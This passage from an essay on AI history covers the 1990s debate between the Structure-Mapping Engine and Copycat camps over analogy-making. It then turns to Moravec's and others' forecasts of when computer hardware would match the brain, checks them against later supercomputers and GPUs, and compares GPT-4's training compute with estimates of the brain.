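         flow(water, beaker, vial) )
  cause( flow(water, beaker, vial),
         falls(pressure(beaker)) )
  greater(width(beaker), width(vial))
  liquid(water)

Heat (target)
  cause( greater(temperature(coffee), temperature(ice)),
         flow(heat, coffee, ice) )
  liquid(coffee)
```

The base contains one useful fact that the target lacks: the flow lowers the pressure in the beaker. It also contains irrelevant facts, such as the beaker being wider than the vial.

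Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, describe a procedure that begins with small matches and builds up to complete interpretations. Applied to water and heat, it works as follows:

1. SME pairs statements that use the same relation, such as "cause" with "cause" and "greater" with "greater". It doesn't yet check whether the pairs are compatible. Pressure and temperature are different, but each assigns a value to an object, and SME allows such functions to match if this lets a larger structure match. Width can match temperature for the same reason.
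2. If two statements correspond, their parts must also correspond, in the same order. SME therefore discards any match between "the flow makes the pressure fall" and the causal statement about heat. One has a flow as its cause, and the other has a difference in temperature.
3. Each item can have only one counterpart. The flows match only if water corresponds to heat, whereas the two statements about liquids match only if water corresponds to coffee, so SME cannot use both. The difference in temperature can correspond to the difference in pressure or the difference in width, but not to both. SME gathers compatible matches into a few rival interpretations.
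4. It scores each interpretation, and gives higher scores to connected systems of relations.
5. It takes statements from the base that are connected to an interpretation but have no counterpart in the target, and translates them into guesses about the target.

Gentner called the preference for connected relations systematicity. A score can include it by letting a match pass points to the smaller matches inside it. Suppose that each matched statement earns one point, and also receives the points of any matched statement that contains it:

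| Interpretation | Matched statements | Points earned | Points including those passed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure corresponds to temperature | cause, greater, flow | 3 | 5 |
| Width corresponds to temperature | greater, flow | 2 | 2 |
| Water corresponds to coffee | liquid | 1 | 1 |

In the pressure interpretation, the match between the causal statements adds one point to the match between the differences and another to the match between the flows. Three unconnected matches would have scored only 3. The width interpretation cannot include the causal match, because pressure, not width, causes the flow in the base. SME used different numbers but gave connected matches extra points in the same way.

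The last step shows the reason for this preference. SME takes the unmatched statement about falling pressure, replaces the beaker with the coffee and pressure with temperature, and arrives at the correct guess that the flow of heat makes the coffee's temperature fall. With the width interpretation, pressure would have no counterpart, and the program could at best guess that the coffee's pressure falls. It could infer nothing about heat from the fact that water and coffee are both liquids.

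Hofstadter complained in 1995 that SME's search through all consistent interpretations was psychologically implausible. By then SME had a faster method, which starts with a high-scoring group of matches and adds others compatible with it. Forbus and colleagues pointed out that this version does not search exhaustively.

The mapping also depends heavily on the person who writes the descriptions. Both descriptions use the relation "flow", and thinking of heat as something that flows is already a large part of the analogy. If the writer had instead put "the coffee warms the ice", the flows and the causal statements that contain them would not match. Only the differences would still match, and SME would have no basis for choosing pressure over width. SME would produce the same mapping with arbitrary symbols, but words such as "heat" and "water" make the writer's contribution easy to overlook,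 as "plants" does in Cyc's frame for irrigation.

### The 1998 reply

Forbus and colleagues first objected to a statement by Chalmers and colleagues that SME was said to discover the analogy between an atom and the solar system. SME's builders had claimed only that the program could map one onto the other once it had both. Discovering the analogy would also require recalling the solar system when thinking about an atom.

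Morrison and Dietrich had made the same correction three years earlier, though they thought Gentner's own papers were unclear about whether her theory covered making analogies or only understanding them. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system usually already knows something about both. Ready-made descriptions are therefore a reasonable starting point for a program that models this listener, but not for one that models Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who thought of the atom in this way. Morrison and Dietrich concluded that the two groups did not really disagree, because Gentner wanted to know what analogies in all domains have in common, while Hofstadter wanted to know how descriptions arise.

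Their distinction answers the complaint that SME didn't discover anything, but it doesn't settle whether changing a description can be separated from mapping. A listener may also need to change their description of an atom to understand the comparison. If that process can't be separated from mapping, SME is wrong about understanding analogies too.

Forbus and colleagues accepted that describing and comparing affect each other, but denied that this makes them one process. The lungs and the circulation also depend on each other, yet physiologists learn a great deal by studying them separately. A program could compare two rough descriptions, use the result to decide what to look for, add what it finds and compare again. In an experiment by Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, people compared an ambiguous drawing with one of two others and listed what the two drawings had in common. They reported three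 prongs when the other drawing had three, and four when it had four. Forbus and colleagues thought that alternating between comparison and visual search could explain this.

The result is a problem for a program that must finish describing each object before it compares them. It doesn't show that description and comparison are inseparable, but it is consistent with that claim, because Copycat also changes its description of one string when it compares it with another.

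### A hot brick in cold water

The strongest evidence in the reply came from PHINEAS, a program Falkenhainer had written in the late 1980s that used SME as one of several parts. In one test, it received a description of how temperatures change when someone puts a hot brick into cold water. It had no theory of heat, so its physics module could not explain the changes. PHINEAS searched its store of explained examples and found one in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal. SME then matched the two patterns of change and transferred the explanation, producing a new process much like heat flow, with temperature in place of pressure.

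This hypothesis was incomplete, because liquid flow requires a path and the program had not yet identified what would serve as a path for heat. It filled the gap using the knowledge that a fluid path is a kind of connection and that an object immersed in a liquid is in contact with it. PHINEAS then ran a simulation to check that the new theory predicted the observed temperatures. It could then apply the theory to other situations, whereas Copycat cannot keep anything it works out.

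Chalmers and colleagues had said that programs like SME used very small descriptions and would need radical changes to handle large ones. Forbus and colleagues responded by counting. They compared Copycat's puzzle about ijk with a heat problem for PHINEAS:

| | Copycat | PHINEAS |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of relation available | 26 | 174 |
| Rules | 24 types of codelet and 41 permitted slippages | 64 rules and 19 longer definitions of physical situations and processes |
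| Objects in the problem | 9 | 11 |
| Relations in the problem | 15 | 88 |

The figures show that SME could work with descriptions several times larger than Copycat's, but not how much selection came before the program ran. Someone watching a brick in a bucket could notice its colour, its maker's stamp or the splash, and a description made of 88 relations about temperature and contact leaves out most of that.

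More importantly, many of PHINEAS's descriptions came from another program, written for a different purpose, so nobody could have tailored each of them to a particular analogy. But their independence was limited, because Forbus had written that physics program himself, using his own theory of physical processes. PHINEAS also stored its examples under general patterns of behaviour, such as two quantities approaching each other. Both the brick and the liquid fit that pattern, so PHINEAS had already paired them before SME compared them. Forbus and colleagues admitted that this method of retrieval was the least plausible part of PHINEAS as a model of human thinking.

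They replaced it in later work with a program called MAC/FAC, short for "many are called but few are chosen". It makes a quick, crude comparison with everything in memory and then runs SME on the few best candidates. Experiments had suggested a similar division in people, who tend to be reminded of things that look alike on the surface but judge an analogy by its structure once they have both situations in front of them. This is a good reason to study recall and mapping separately, since a model that treated analogy as one process might not have revealed the difference. This difference has less bearing on whether people can separate mapping from perception.

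### What Copycat cannot compare

Forbus and colleagues also answered the charge of hand-coding by arguing that Copycat's slippages were hand-coded too. They used a puzzle that mixes two domains to illustrate the problem with setting slippages in advance. If abc changes to abd, should Mercury, Venus, Earth change to Mercury, Venus, Mars or to Mercury, Venus, Jupiter?

Mars is the better answer because it follows Earth, just as d follows c. SME could find this answer if it had the order of the letters and the planets' distances from the sun, because it can match one ordered quantity with another. However much separate knowledge of letters and planets Copycat had, it would still need a link, entered beforehand, that allowed "closer to the sun" to replace "earlier in the alphabet".

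This is a real limitation, but SME's advantage also depends on wording. In another example from Forbus and colleagues, Fred is louder than Gina and Bruno is bigger than Peewee. SME cannot match "louder" with "bigger", but it can match the two situations if they are written as Fred's loudness being greater than Gina's and Bruno's size being greater than Peewee's. The group had two ways to reduce this dependence. PHINEAS could match different relations if they had a close common ancestor in its hierarchy of concepts and the match led to a better analogy. The group preferred to break relations into smaller parts and look for identical parts.

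Some evidence from children supported the second method. Kotovsky and Gentner asked four-year-olds to match a pattern such as black-grey-black with either big-little-big or big-big-little. At first the children did no better than chance. They improved after practising with patterns of one kind at a time, or after learning words for patterns such as symmetry. Forbus and colleagues suggested that the children had begun to describe size and colour in common terms. If so, people learn to form uniform descriptions, which makes such descriptions less artificial than Chalmers and colleagues thought. But a program whose programmers supply these descriptions doesn't explain how people learn to form them.

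Critics also argued that a designer may unknowingly fit a mechanism to the peculiarities of one small domain. Copycat can describe ttt as a group of three or as a group of the letter t, but it cannot use both descriptions to match ttt with uuu. People readily use several similarities at once and think they make a match better. Forbus and colleagues suspected that the restriction existed to keep one letter from matching several others. Computer vision researchers had run into similar trouble with the blocks world in the 1970s. They gave programs perfect line drawings and assumed that all lines were straight, and many of the programs failed on anything else.

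### Average people and sparkling minds

The groups also disagreed about how to test a model of thought. Gentner's group ran experiments on large numbers of people and compared the results with SME's. In one, people saw a picture of a robot repairing something and another of a person repairing a robot. They could match the two robots by appearance or the two repairers by role. People usually matched the repairers, and they did not mix the two ways of matching. SME produced the same two interpretations and usually ranked the one based on roles higher.

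Hofstadter thought such experiments were mostly unnecessary. He believed that a few friends could judge in conversation whether a program's common answers were obvious and its best-rated ones were elegant. He also saw little point in averaging the taste of novices when he could try to model an exceptional thinker such as the physicist Richard Feynman.

Forbus and colleagues replied that this method makes it hard to discover one's own mistakes, and that people cannot observe all their mental processes. An early experiment by Mitchell comparing Copycat with people had given mixed results. Hofstadter himself had written that if earlier puzzles change the answers people prefer, they should change the program's preferences too. An experiment published in 1996 found that letter-string puzzles do affect people in this way, but Copycat cannot reproduce the effect because it has no memory between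 puzzles.

### The case for microdomains

Hofstadter's group had not claimed that letter strings were realistic. In the passages that Moson collected, Chalmers and colleagues explain that a full model of high-level perception would have to build on low-level perception, such as vision, and that the real world contained too much information for this to be practical. They chose a world small enough for a program to decide for itself what matters, rather than wait for others to solve vision or use descriptions that people had prepared. In the mrrjjj puzzle, for example, Copycat has to discover that the lengths of the letter groups are relevant.

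Forbus and colleagues answered that Copycat also starts from a prepared description, since its letters are already identified. This is true, but it misses part of the argument. Copycat's designers removed the shapes of letters from every puzzle before anyone knew which analogies the program would have to make, whereas the writer of the descriptions of water and heat could decide what to include with a particular analogy in mind. Hofstadter's group could therefore defend Copycat's input as less tailored, even though it contains far less information.

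In *Probing the Emergent Behavior of Tabletop*, Hofstadter and French (1992) presented Tabletop, the group's program for a second domain, as an architecture that unites high-level perception with analogy-making. Forbus and colleagues saw it as further evidence of the problem, since Tabletop relied just as heavily on knowledge of its own domain.

In *Hofstadter's quest*, Dennett (1996) credited the work in small domains with showing how metaphor and creative exploration can arise from many mechanical parts without central control. The programs show that this is possible, but not that people think this way.

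A reviewer in *AI Magazine* took a position between the groups when Hofstadter's book appeared in 1995. The reviewer agreed that critics were wrong to dismiss the programs just because their domains were small. Programs about science or politics also restrict their domains to make problems manageable, and their builders had not always admitted how much this helped the programs succeed.

But the reviewer thought that microdomains could hide assumptions too, and that it was unclear how much of the success of Hofstadter's programs came from leaving difficult questions of representation to low-level perception. The reviewer also saw a double standard. Hofstadter criticised SME because its symbols had no meaning to the program, yet defended Copycat by saying that an observer could work out what its "successor" symbol meant by watching when it became active. An observer who kept seeing one of SME's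 symbols alongside water and ice could work out in the same way that it meant "melts".

The reviewer thought that Hofstadter's basic ideas might be right but that he too often defended them with analogies, ridicule and appeals to intuition. Hofstadter had written that AI research was 90 per cent intuition, and the reviewer replied that the other 10 per cent might be the basis of a future science. The reviewer also suggested that a program might learn its codelets through a process modelled on evolution, which would have answered the objection that designers wrote them all in advance.

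### What each side still had to show

A useful test of SME would have had people describe many situations without knowing which ones would be compared. If SME usually produced the same analogy between water and heat from different writers' descriptions, the result could not depend mainly on their choice of words. If the analogy appeared only when both writers happened to use "flow", Chalmers and colleagues would have been largely right. Cyc could have supplied some of the descriptions, since its staff had written about thousands of subjects for other purposes. But they had also deliberately used uniform terms, as in the frames for irrigation and teaching, so a success with Cyc might have been partly due to those terms.

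The corresponding test for Copycat would have been to replace its concepts with a network that a program had learned or outsiders had built, while keeping the codelets' search method, the spreading activation and the temperature unchanged. If the program still found good analogies, its success would be due mainly to the mechanism. If it needed new settings and specially written codelets for each subject, its success with letters would be weak evidence about thought in general. Comparing its errors with people's in both domains would have shown whether it was also a good model of human thinking.

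Neither test could easily show whether perception and mapping are inseparable in principle. A program that alternated rapidly between the two might behave the same as one that combined them. Mitchell herself had distinguished the parts of Copycat that build descriptions from the parts that compare them. The practical question was whether researchers could improve one part without redesigning the other.

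Forbus's group had to show that SME's results came from the program and not from the descriptions it was given. By 1998 the group had a partial answer in PHINEAS, and could strengthen it by running the same SME on each new set of descriptions from an independent source. Hofstadter's group had to show that its mechanism worked in other domains, which was harder with the programs it had. Every new domain required a new program with new hand-built concepts, so even a success would not show whether the mechanism or the people who had adapted it were responsible.

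## Hardware forecasts of 1988–2000 and the computers that came

Lenat thought that AI programs lacked knowledge, and Hofstadter thought that nobody understood the mechanisms of thought. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had a third explanation, that computers were too slow. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that a machine needed about 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second, then the usual measure of computer speed) to match a person. He expected home computers to have that much power before 2030.

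Moravec had held this view since the early 1970s, when he worked on computer vision at Stanford and found the laboratory's main computer far too slow even for simple stereoscopic vision in real time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and that AI instead needed theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

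### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec blamed slow progress in AI on the computers its researchers used. In 1960 the leading AI centres had some of the largest computers in the world, which ran at a large fraction of 1 MIPS. Over the next 30 years computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful. But AI groups bought cheaper and cheaper machines, and in 1990 a typical researcher's workstation still ran at about 1 MIPS. After that, the power available to a single AI program doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. In the same years programs began to recognise speech, read handwriting and steer vehicles across the country.

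His own field gave him a rough scale:

| Speed | What a vision program could do in real time |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Follow a white line or spot |
| 10 MIPS | Follow a complicated grey pattern |
| 100 MIPS | Follow a road |
| 1,000 MIPS | Perceive the rough layout of a space in three dimensions |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find an object in clutter |

The last row was an extrapolation from programs that took about an hour to do the job at 10 MIPS.

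Faster computers also changed how people wrote the programs. In the late 1980s, programs that read printed text on 10-MIPS machines used programmers' descriptions of letter shapes. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones learned everything that way. If the same happened with common sense, faster computers would eventually make Lenat's hand-written assertions unnecessary.

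Robin Hanson, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that Moravec's examples were a biased sample. He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they believed computer speed limited progress there, and had chosen subjects where they thought knowledge was the limit. Progress that tracked computer speed in chess, vision and speech therefore implied little about work in the other subjects, including Cyc.

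Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had tried to reach full intelligence by using only the conscious surface of thought. He wrote that most intuition was unconscious and required trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. This conceded part of Hanson's point, because a faster computer does not by itself supply that knowledge. When Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the gathering of knowledge, Moravec answered only that other bottlenecks might appear in extreme cases and that computer power determined the rate of progress for now.

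Hanson also asked whether, on this theory, the field should dismiss most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked out what would happen if a computer had 100 MIPS in the first year, human-level AI needed 100 million, and the cost of computing halved annually:

| Researchers | Computer power for each, at the start | Year in which the hardware is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
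| 1,000 | 100 MIPS | 20 |
| 500 | 200 MIPS | 19 |
| 125 | 800 MIPS | 17 |
| 10 | 10,000 MIPS | 14 |

Losing 99 per cent of the researchers would bring the hardware forward by only six years, and he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. He therefore did not think speed alone was enough. Programmers still had to discover the methods, and he expected them to do so through many small improvements on ever faster machines. Hanson replied that if a large workforce had no disadvantages, the model implied that AI research should stop at once and that millions of people should be hired on the day the hardware became cheap.

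### From the retina to the brain

To find out how much power a person's brain was worth, Moravec looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose work a program could already do. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Its output travels along about a million nerve fibres, each of which reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina does this about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The rest is multiplication:

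```
1,000,000 detections x 100 instructions      = 100 million instructions per image
100 million instructions x 10 images/second  = 1,000 MIPS for the retina
1,000 MIPS x 100,000                         = 100 million MIPS for the brain
```

The factor of 100,000 is the brain's volume divided by the retina's. One hundred million MIPS is 100 trillion, or 10^14, instructions a second.

The first two lines compare a program with tissue that does the same known job, and an error there is unlikely to exceed a factor of ten or so. The third line relies on the assumption that every cubic millimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic millimetre of retina. It also depends on the size of the retina, which Moravec gave only roughly, as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, or at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is 30,000 times that size,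 so a ratio of 100,000 requires a retina about a third of that maximum.

Scaling by number of neurons lowers the estimate to 1 million MIPS, because Moravec's own counts of 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain give a factor of 1,000. Anders Sandberg raised this point in the peer commentary, but he got the direction wrong and concluded that Moravec's figure might be too small. Moravec defended scaling by volume, arguing that a given amount of tissue needs about the same resources from the body whether it forms two small neurons or one large one. Evolution should therefore have maximized the useful computing per unit of volume.

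Sandberg also made an estimate of his own. He divided the cortex into about 100 million columns of 100 neurons, gave each column connections to 1 per cent of the others, and counted the signals passing between them. At one instruction per signal, this came to 10 billion MIPS, 100 times Moravec's figure. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, counted signals between individual neurons:

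```
10^11 neurons x 5,000 synapses x 100 signals/second x 5 bits  =  about 10^17 a second
```

A synapse is a junction through which one neuron signals another. Bostrom, a philosopher, treated the estimate based on counting synaptic signals as an upper limit and Moravec's 10^14 as a plausible lower figure, because the brain seems to use many neurons to send the same signal. Moravec objected to any count of signals because a lot of activity can produce a simple result.

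Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary program needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Deep Blue was worth about 3 million MIPS at chess, or one thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, and a brain worth 1 billion MIPS working at one three-hundredth efficiency would have fitted the match equally well.

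A separate estimate put the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, assuming 100 trillion synapses that each store one byte. The brain would then have one megabyte per MIPS, about the same ratio as computers of the time, and Moravec expected that ratio to continue in later computers.

### The dates

Moravec had been making such forecasts since 1974. His 2004 account shows that the estimate of the brain's power rose a hundredfold over the years, while the machine he expected to supply it became much cheaper:

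| Made in | Operations a second for a brain | How computers would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, in about ten years, with funding on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, in about 20 years, with effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| 1988 | 10^13 | A cheap computer by 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer by about 2030 |

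The first two dates depended on large projects that nobody funded. Moravec already used the retina for his 1988 figure, in *Mind Children*. There he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10^13 operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. In 2004 he remembered the cheaper machine as costing $10,000. He also remembered scaling by neuron count in 1988, but the counts he published ten years later would have given 10^12, so he must have used other numbers or made some adjustment.

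In 1998 he raised the target tenfold but hardly changed the date, because he now believed that computers were improving faster. Going from that year's 500 MIPS to 100 million MIPS takes between 17 and 18 doublings. The hardware would arrive around 2016 at one doubling a year, the latest rate he reported. It would arrive in 2024 at one doubling every 18 months and in 2033 at one every two years. His forecast of the 2020s therefore allowed for some slowdown.

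In 1998, Moravec expected computers to match people in every skill within about 50 years, though he did not claim that a machine would become intelligent as soon as it was fast enough. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) gave a more detailed schedule. Between 2000 and 2010, robots performing a billion operations a second, with roughly the brainpower of a reptile, would clean bathrooms and cook meals from fresh ingredients. Their successors would learn from reward and punishment by 2020, imagine their actions in advance by 2030, and reason like people by 2040.

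In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that within 30 years people would have the means to create intelligence greater than their own. He called this the Singularity because he thought nobody could foresee what would follow. He said he would be surprised if the Singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge based these dates largely on the steady growth of computing power and did no calculation of his own. He expected programmers to go through many false starts, so he thought thinking machines would come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than brains. He also described how he might be wrong. If designers failed to automate the increasingly complex work of designing computers, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up".

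Participants at an August 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines disagreed widely about how far computers were from matching the brain's raw power. According to Vinge, most accepted Moravec's estimate of 10 to 40 years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons did far more computing than generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of 10 billion. If computing power doubled every 18 months, closing the smaller gap would take 15 years and closing the larger one would take 50.

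### Lenat, Minsky and Hofstadter on speed

Lenat thought faster computers would help little. Eighteen years after he left Stanford, *Stanford Magazine* reported his view that computers needed common sense, not faster chips or bigger memories. In *Happy Birthday, HAL*, a *Wired* article about the fictional computer, Garfinkel (1997) quoted him as saying that almost all of the difference between HAL and an ordinary PC was understanding, by which he meant the knowledge that people share. The same article contains evidence for Moravec's side. Commercial speech recognition improved whenever PCs became faster, and programs that could follow continuous speech needed much more computing power than those that required a pause after each word.

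If ten assertions apply at each step of a chain of reasoning, a computer 1,000 times as fast can search three steps further in the same time. That might have let Cyc answer some of the questions it failed to answer, but it would not have given Cyc missing facts, such as that bread is not a drink. Moravec had the opposite worry in 1991. He thought that loading a reasoning program with the details of everyday life would overwhelm the computers of the day, because each new fact could interact with all the others. On his account, Lenat needed faster machines because he was adding knowledge.

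Marvin Minsky sided with Lenat. Both spoke at a conference in March 2000, and Robert Bradbury described their talks on the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed how technology might transform human life. He reported that both men thought researchers had to think very hard about representations, heuristics and algorithms, and that robot dogs and artificial facial expressions would not advance the field. Lenat said Cyc had answered a question about war in the Middle East and oil shipments that experts at an unnamed agency had been unable to answer. Bradbury noted that Lenat had not said how often Cyc failed. He also excused Cyc on the grounds that computers were still slow, an argument Lenat had not made.

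Hofstadter took the hardware forecasts seriously enough to organise a public symposium about them at Stanford on 1 April 2000. Its question, as Callison-Burch announced it in *Spiritual Robots Symposium*, was whether computers would surpass people intellectually and spiritually within a few decades. Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued for rapid progress. John Holland, whose work on slot machines had influenced Copycat, answered that researchers understood very little about intelligence and would not get far without better theory. He compared AI to fusion power, on which governments had spent billions over five decades without producing a working reactor.

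Hofstadter's research gives little reason to expect much from speed alone. Copycat usually gave the obvious answer to the mrrjjj puzzle and only rarely the subtler one. A computer a million times as fast would have finished the runs sooner but produced the same proportion of each answer, because the proportions depend on the concepts and formulas the program's designers chose. More speed would have mattered if the designers had wanted to give the program thousands of concepts or have it learn them.

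### The mailing list in 1998

In September 1998, members of the Extropians list spent two weeks arguing about Vinge's prediction. Hanson asked why faster processors should speed up progress. He observed that human progress had sped up enormously over 100,000 years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become far faster over the past century without progress speeding up much.

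Hal Finney, who later summarised Pratt's report on Cyc for the same list, suggested a threshold in *Singularity* (Finney 1998). He argued that computers might still be too weak to make a noticeable contribution, but that if their total power kept growing, it would exceed that of all human brains together within a few decades. If programs also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, the world's ability to solve problems would grow in step. Hanson accepted this as a plausible way to think about growth, but calculated that the economy might then double every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for what Vinge described. Finney's condition about programs also assumes the methods that Hofstadter's group was trying to find.

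Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to build such an AI himself, had published a more dramatic version of the argument. Computers double in speed every two years because engineers improve them. Suppose that by about 2035 the engineers are themselves computers. They take two years to double their own speed, then need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on:

```
2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...  =  4 years
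```

On this reasoning, computing power becomes infinite after four years. Hanson saw no sign of the assumed relationship in the past, since the world's population had tripled since 1930 but computing power was not doubling three times as fast. He also did not expect that hiring twice as many chip designers next year would halve the doubling time. Damien Sullivan added that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and that this feedback had so far produced steady exponential growth rather than an explosion.

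Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback, not to make a forecast. He thought the program's design mattered more than speed. He believed he could build an AI with superhuman scientific abilities within five years if he had computing power equal to one brain and a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He thought he could do it in about ten years with much less computing power, and that a large part of the existing Internet would be enough. He concluded that humanity had already passed the point of no return in 1996. His claim remained untested because he never received the resources to try.

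Hanson doubted that a few brilliant ideas would be enough. He concluded from the record of AI research that intelligence depended on many small insights, which took years of reading and experience to accumulate. This was close to Lenat's position, although Hanson did not mention Cyc in that exchange. It also resembled Moravec's belief in thousands of small engineering improvements.

Vinge replied with a list of outcomes, starting with the most likely. The first was a very sudden Singularity, produced by many small processors working together. The second was no Singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, made this software problem his main objection to Moravec and Kurzweil in *One Half a Manifesto*, which the website Edge published. He saw no evidence that computers were improving fast enough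 to overcome unwieldy software without new ideas that nobody could foresee.

### The machines of the 2000s and 2020s

Forecasters expected supercomputers to reach the brain's power long before home computers did. Bostrom started from the fastest machine of December 1997, which did 1.5 trillion operations a second, and assumed that speeds would double every 12 to 18 months. In 2004 Moravec reported that Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Apple computers into a machine that ran at over 10 trillion operations a second and cost about $6 million. The outcomes below for later supercomputers come from the Top500 list, which ranks them by measured speed. The outcomes for home computers are the theoretical maximum speeds that Nvidia published for its graphics cards, which plug into an ordinary PC.

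| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 | Virginia Tech's cluster, by 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 in a cheap computer by 2020 or 2030 | A $699 card, 2017 |
| Bostrom, 1998: 10^14 in the fastest supercomputer, 2004–2008 | IBM's Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998: 10^17 in the fastest supercomputer, 2015–2024 | IBM's Summit, 2018 |
| Moravec, 1998: 10^14 in a home computer in the 2020s | A $1,999 card, 2025 |

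These are good forecasts for periods of up to 29 years. The last card, Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, is rated at about 105 trillion operations a second. Its list price is close to $1,000 in 1998 dollars, although shops often charged more and the buyer also needs a computer to put it in.

However, the result depends on treating Moravec's instructions and Nvidia's floating-point operations (additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part) as the same unit. An instruction may do one such operation, but it may also fetch a number from memory, compare two numbers or jump to another part of the program. Some instructions do sixteen multiplications at once. Graphics cards reach their high ratings by doing the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at the same time, and they slow down badly when each step depends on the result of the previous one.

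Ordinary processors have fallen well short of Moravec's forecast. A fast desktop processor of the mid-2020s has 16 cores, each running about 5 billion cycles a second and up to roughly 4 instructions per cycle. Its total speed is about 320,000 MIPS, or about 1/300 of what he expected. Speed has doubled about every three years since 1998, when it was 500 MIPS.

The task determines which figure is the fairer test. Moravec calibrated his estimate on edge detection, which repeats the same arithmetic at every point of an image, and a graphics card does this very well. The forecast came true for that kind of work. Cyc's search through chains of assertions, or Copycat's choice of one codelet after another, would gain much less from such a card.

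Even converting between units can change the estimate. In *Building a brain, revisited*, Nagle (1990) started from a figure of 10^14 bits a second in Moravec's 1988 book and assumed that each floating-point operation produces 64 bits. That gives about 1.6 trillion operations a second, equal to the speed of 7,800 chips of a new Motorola model, and Nagle concluded that the technology to build a brain already existed. Moravec gave the 1988 figure as 10 trillion operations a second, about six times Nagle's result. Sandberg warned in 1998 that MIPS was a poor way to compare very different machines, and that estimates in MIPS would be right only to the nearest power of ten.

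Dan Clemmensen argued in the peer commentary that builders might reach human-level power sooner with specialised chips that they could reprogram. Moravec agreed that graphics hardware was a good example of a useful specialised device, but thought its advantage might be fleeting. He reasoned that ordinary processors usually caught up with specialised devices, but they did not catch up with graphics hardware.

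He was further off about memory. He estimated that matching a brain would take 100 million megabytes, or 10^14 bytes. The 2025 card has 32 gigabytes, about 1/3,000 of that. Chip makers increased the speed of arithmetic much faster than the amount of memory they could put beside it.

The forecast for robots was also wrong. Ordinary PCs passed a billion instructions a second around 2000, the power Moravec had thought sufficient for his first general-purpose robots, but by 2010 nobody sold a robot that could clean a bathroom and cook a meal from fresh ingredients. The fastest supercomputer passed his estimate of a whole brain's computing power in 2005, but no program could make it behave like one. This is evidence for those who said that knowledge or design was missing, though supercomputers were too scarce for the years of trial and error that Moravec expected AI to need.

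Vinge's 30 years ended in March 2023. Nobody had created superhuman intelligence by then, though whether people had the means to do so is a matter of opinion. His outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed. So far, his expectation that software would lag behind hardware has fit the record better than his date has.

### Running a program and training it

All these estimates are of how fast a machine must run to behave like a person in real time. If the program learns, the speed needed to run it can differ enormously from the total computation needed to train it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has about 10^11 adjustable numbers, called parameters. It uses about two operations per parameter to produce a word or piece of a word, so producing ten a second takes about 2 trillion operations per second, a fiftieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Training such a model means processing hundreds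 of billions of words and adjusting the parameters throughout.

For a comparison with human learning, suppose that a brain does 10^14 operations a second for the first 20 years of life:

```
10^14 a second x 630 million seconds  =  about 6 x 10^22 operations
```

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in June 2025 that OpenAI had used about 2 x 10^25 floating-point operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. That is some 300 times as much. The ratio depends heavily on which estimate of the brain one accepts:

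| Operations a second for a brain | Total in 20 years | GPT-4's training in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 6 x 10^22 | 300 times as much |
| 10^16 (Sandberg) | 6 x 10^24 | 3 times as much |
| 10^17 (Bostrom's upper limit) | 6 x 10^25 | A third as much |

The comparison also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before the 20 years began, as Lenat and Feigenbaum had pointed out in 1987. And a person spends much of those 20 years asleep or using the brain to walk and see.

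Moravec distinguished training from use. He predicted that manufacturers would train programs on large computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those in the robots, and copy the results into every machine they sold. Companies distribute language models in much the same way. But his factor of 1,000 was too low. A computer with 1,000 times the speed he estimated for the human brain would need more than six years to train GPT-4. Training it in 100 days would require about 23,000 times the brain's estimated speed.

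A single home computer running at 10^14 operations a second would need about 6,000 years to train a language model like GPT-4. The best supercomputers of 1998, which Moravec credited with a few million MIPS, would have needed about 200,000 years. So even if someone had known in 1998 how to build such a model, no computer could have trained it. Moravec was right that hardware was an obstacle to acquiring knowledge this way.

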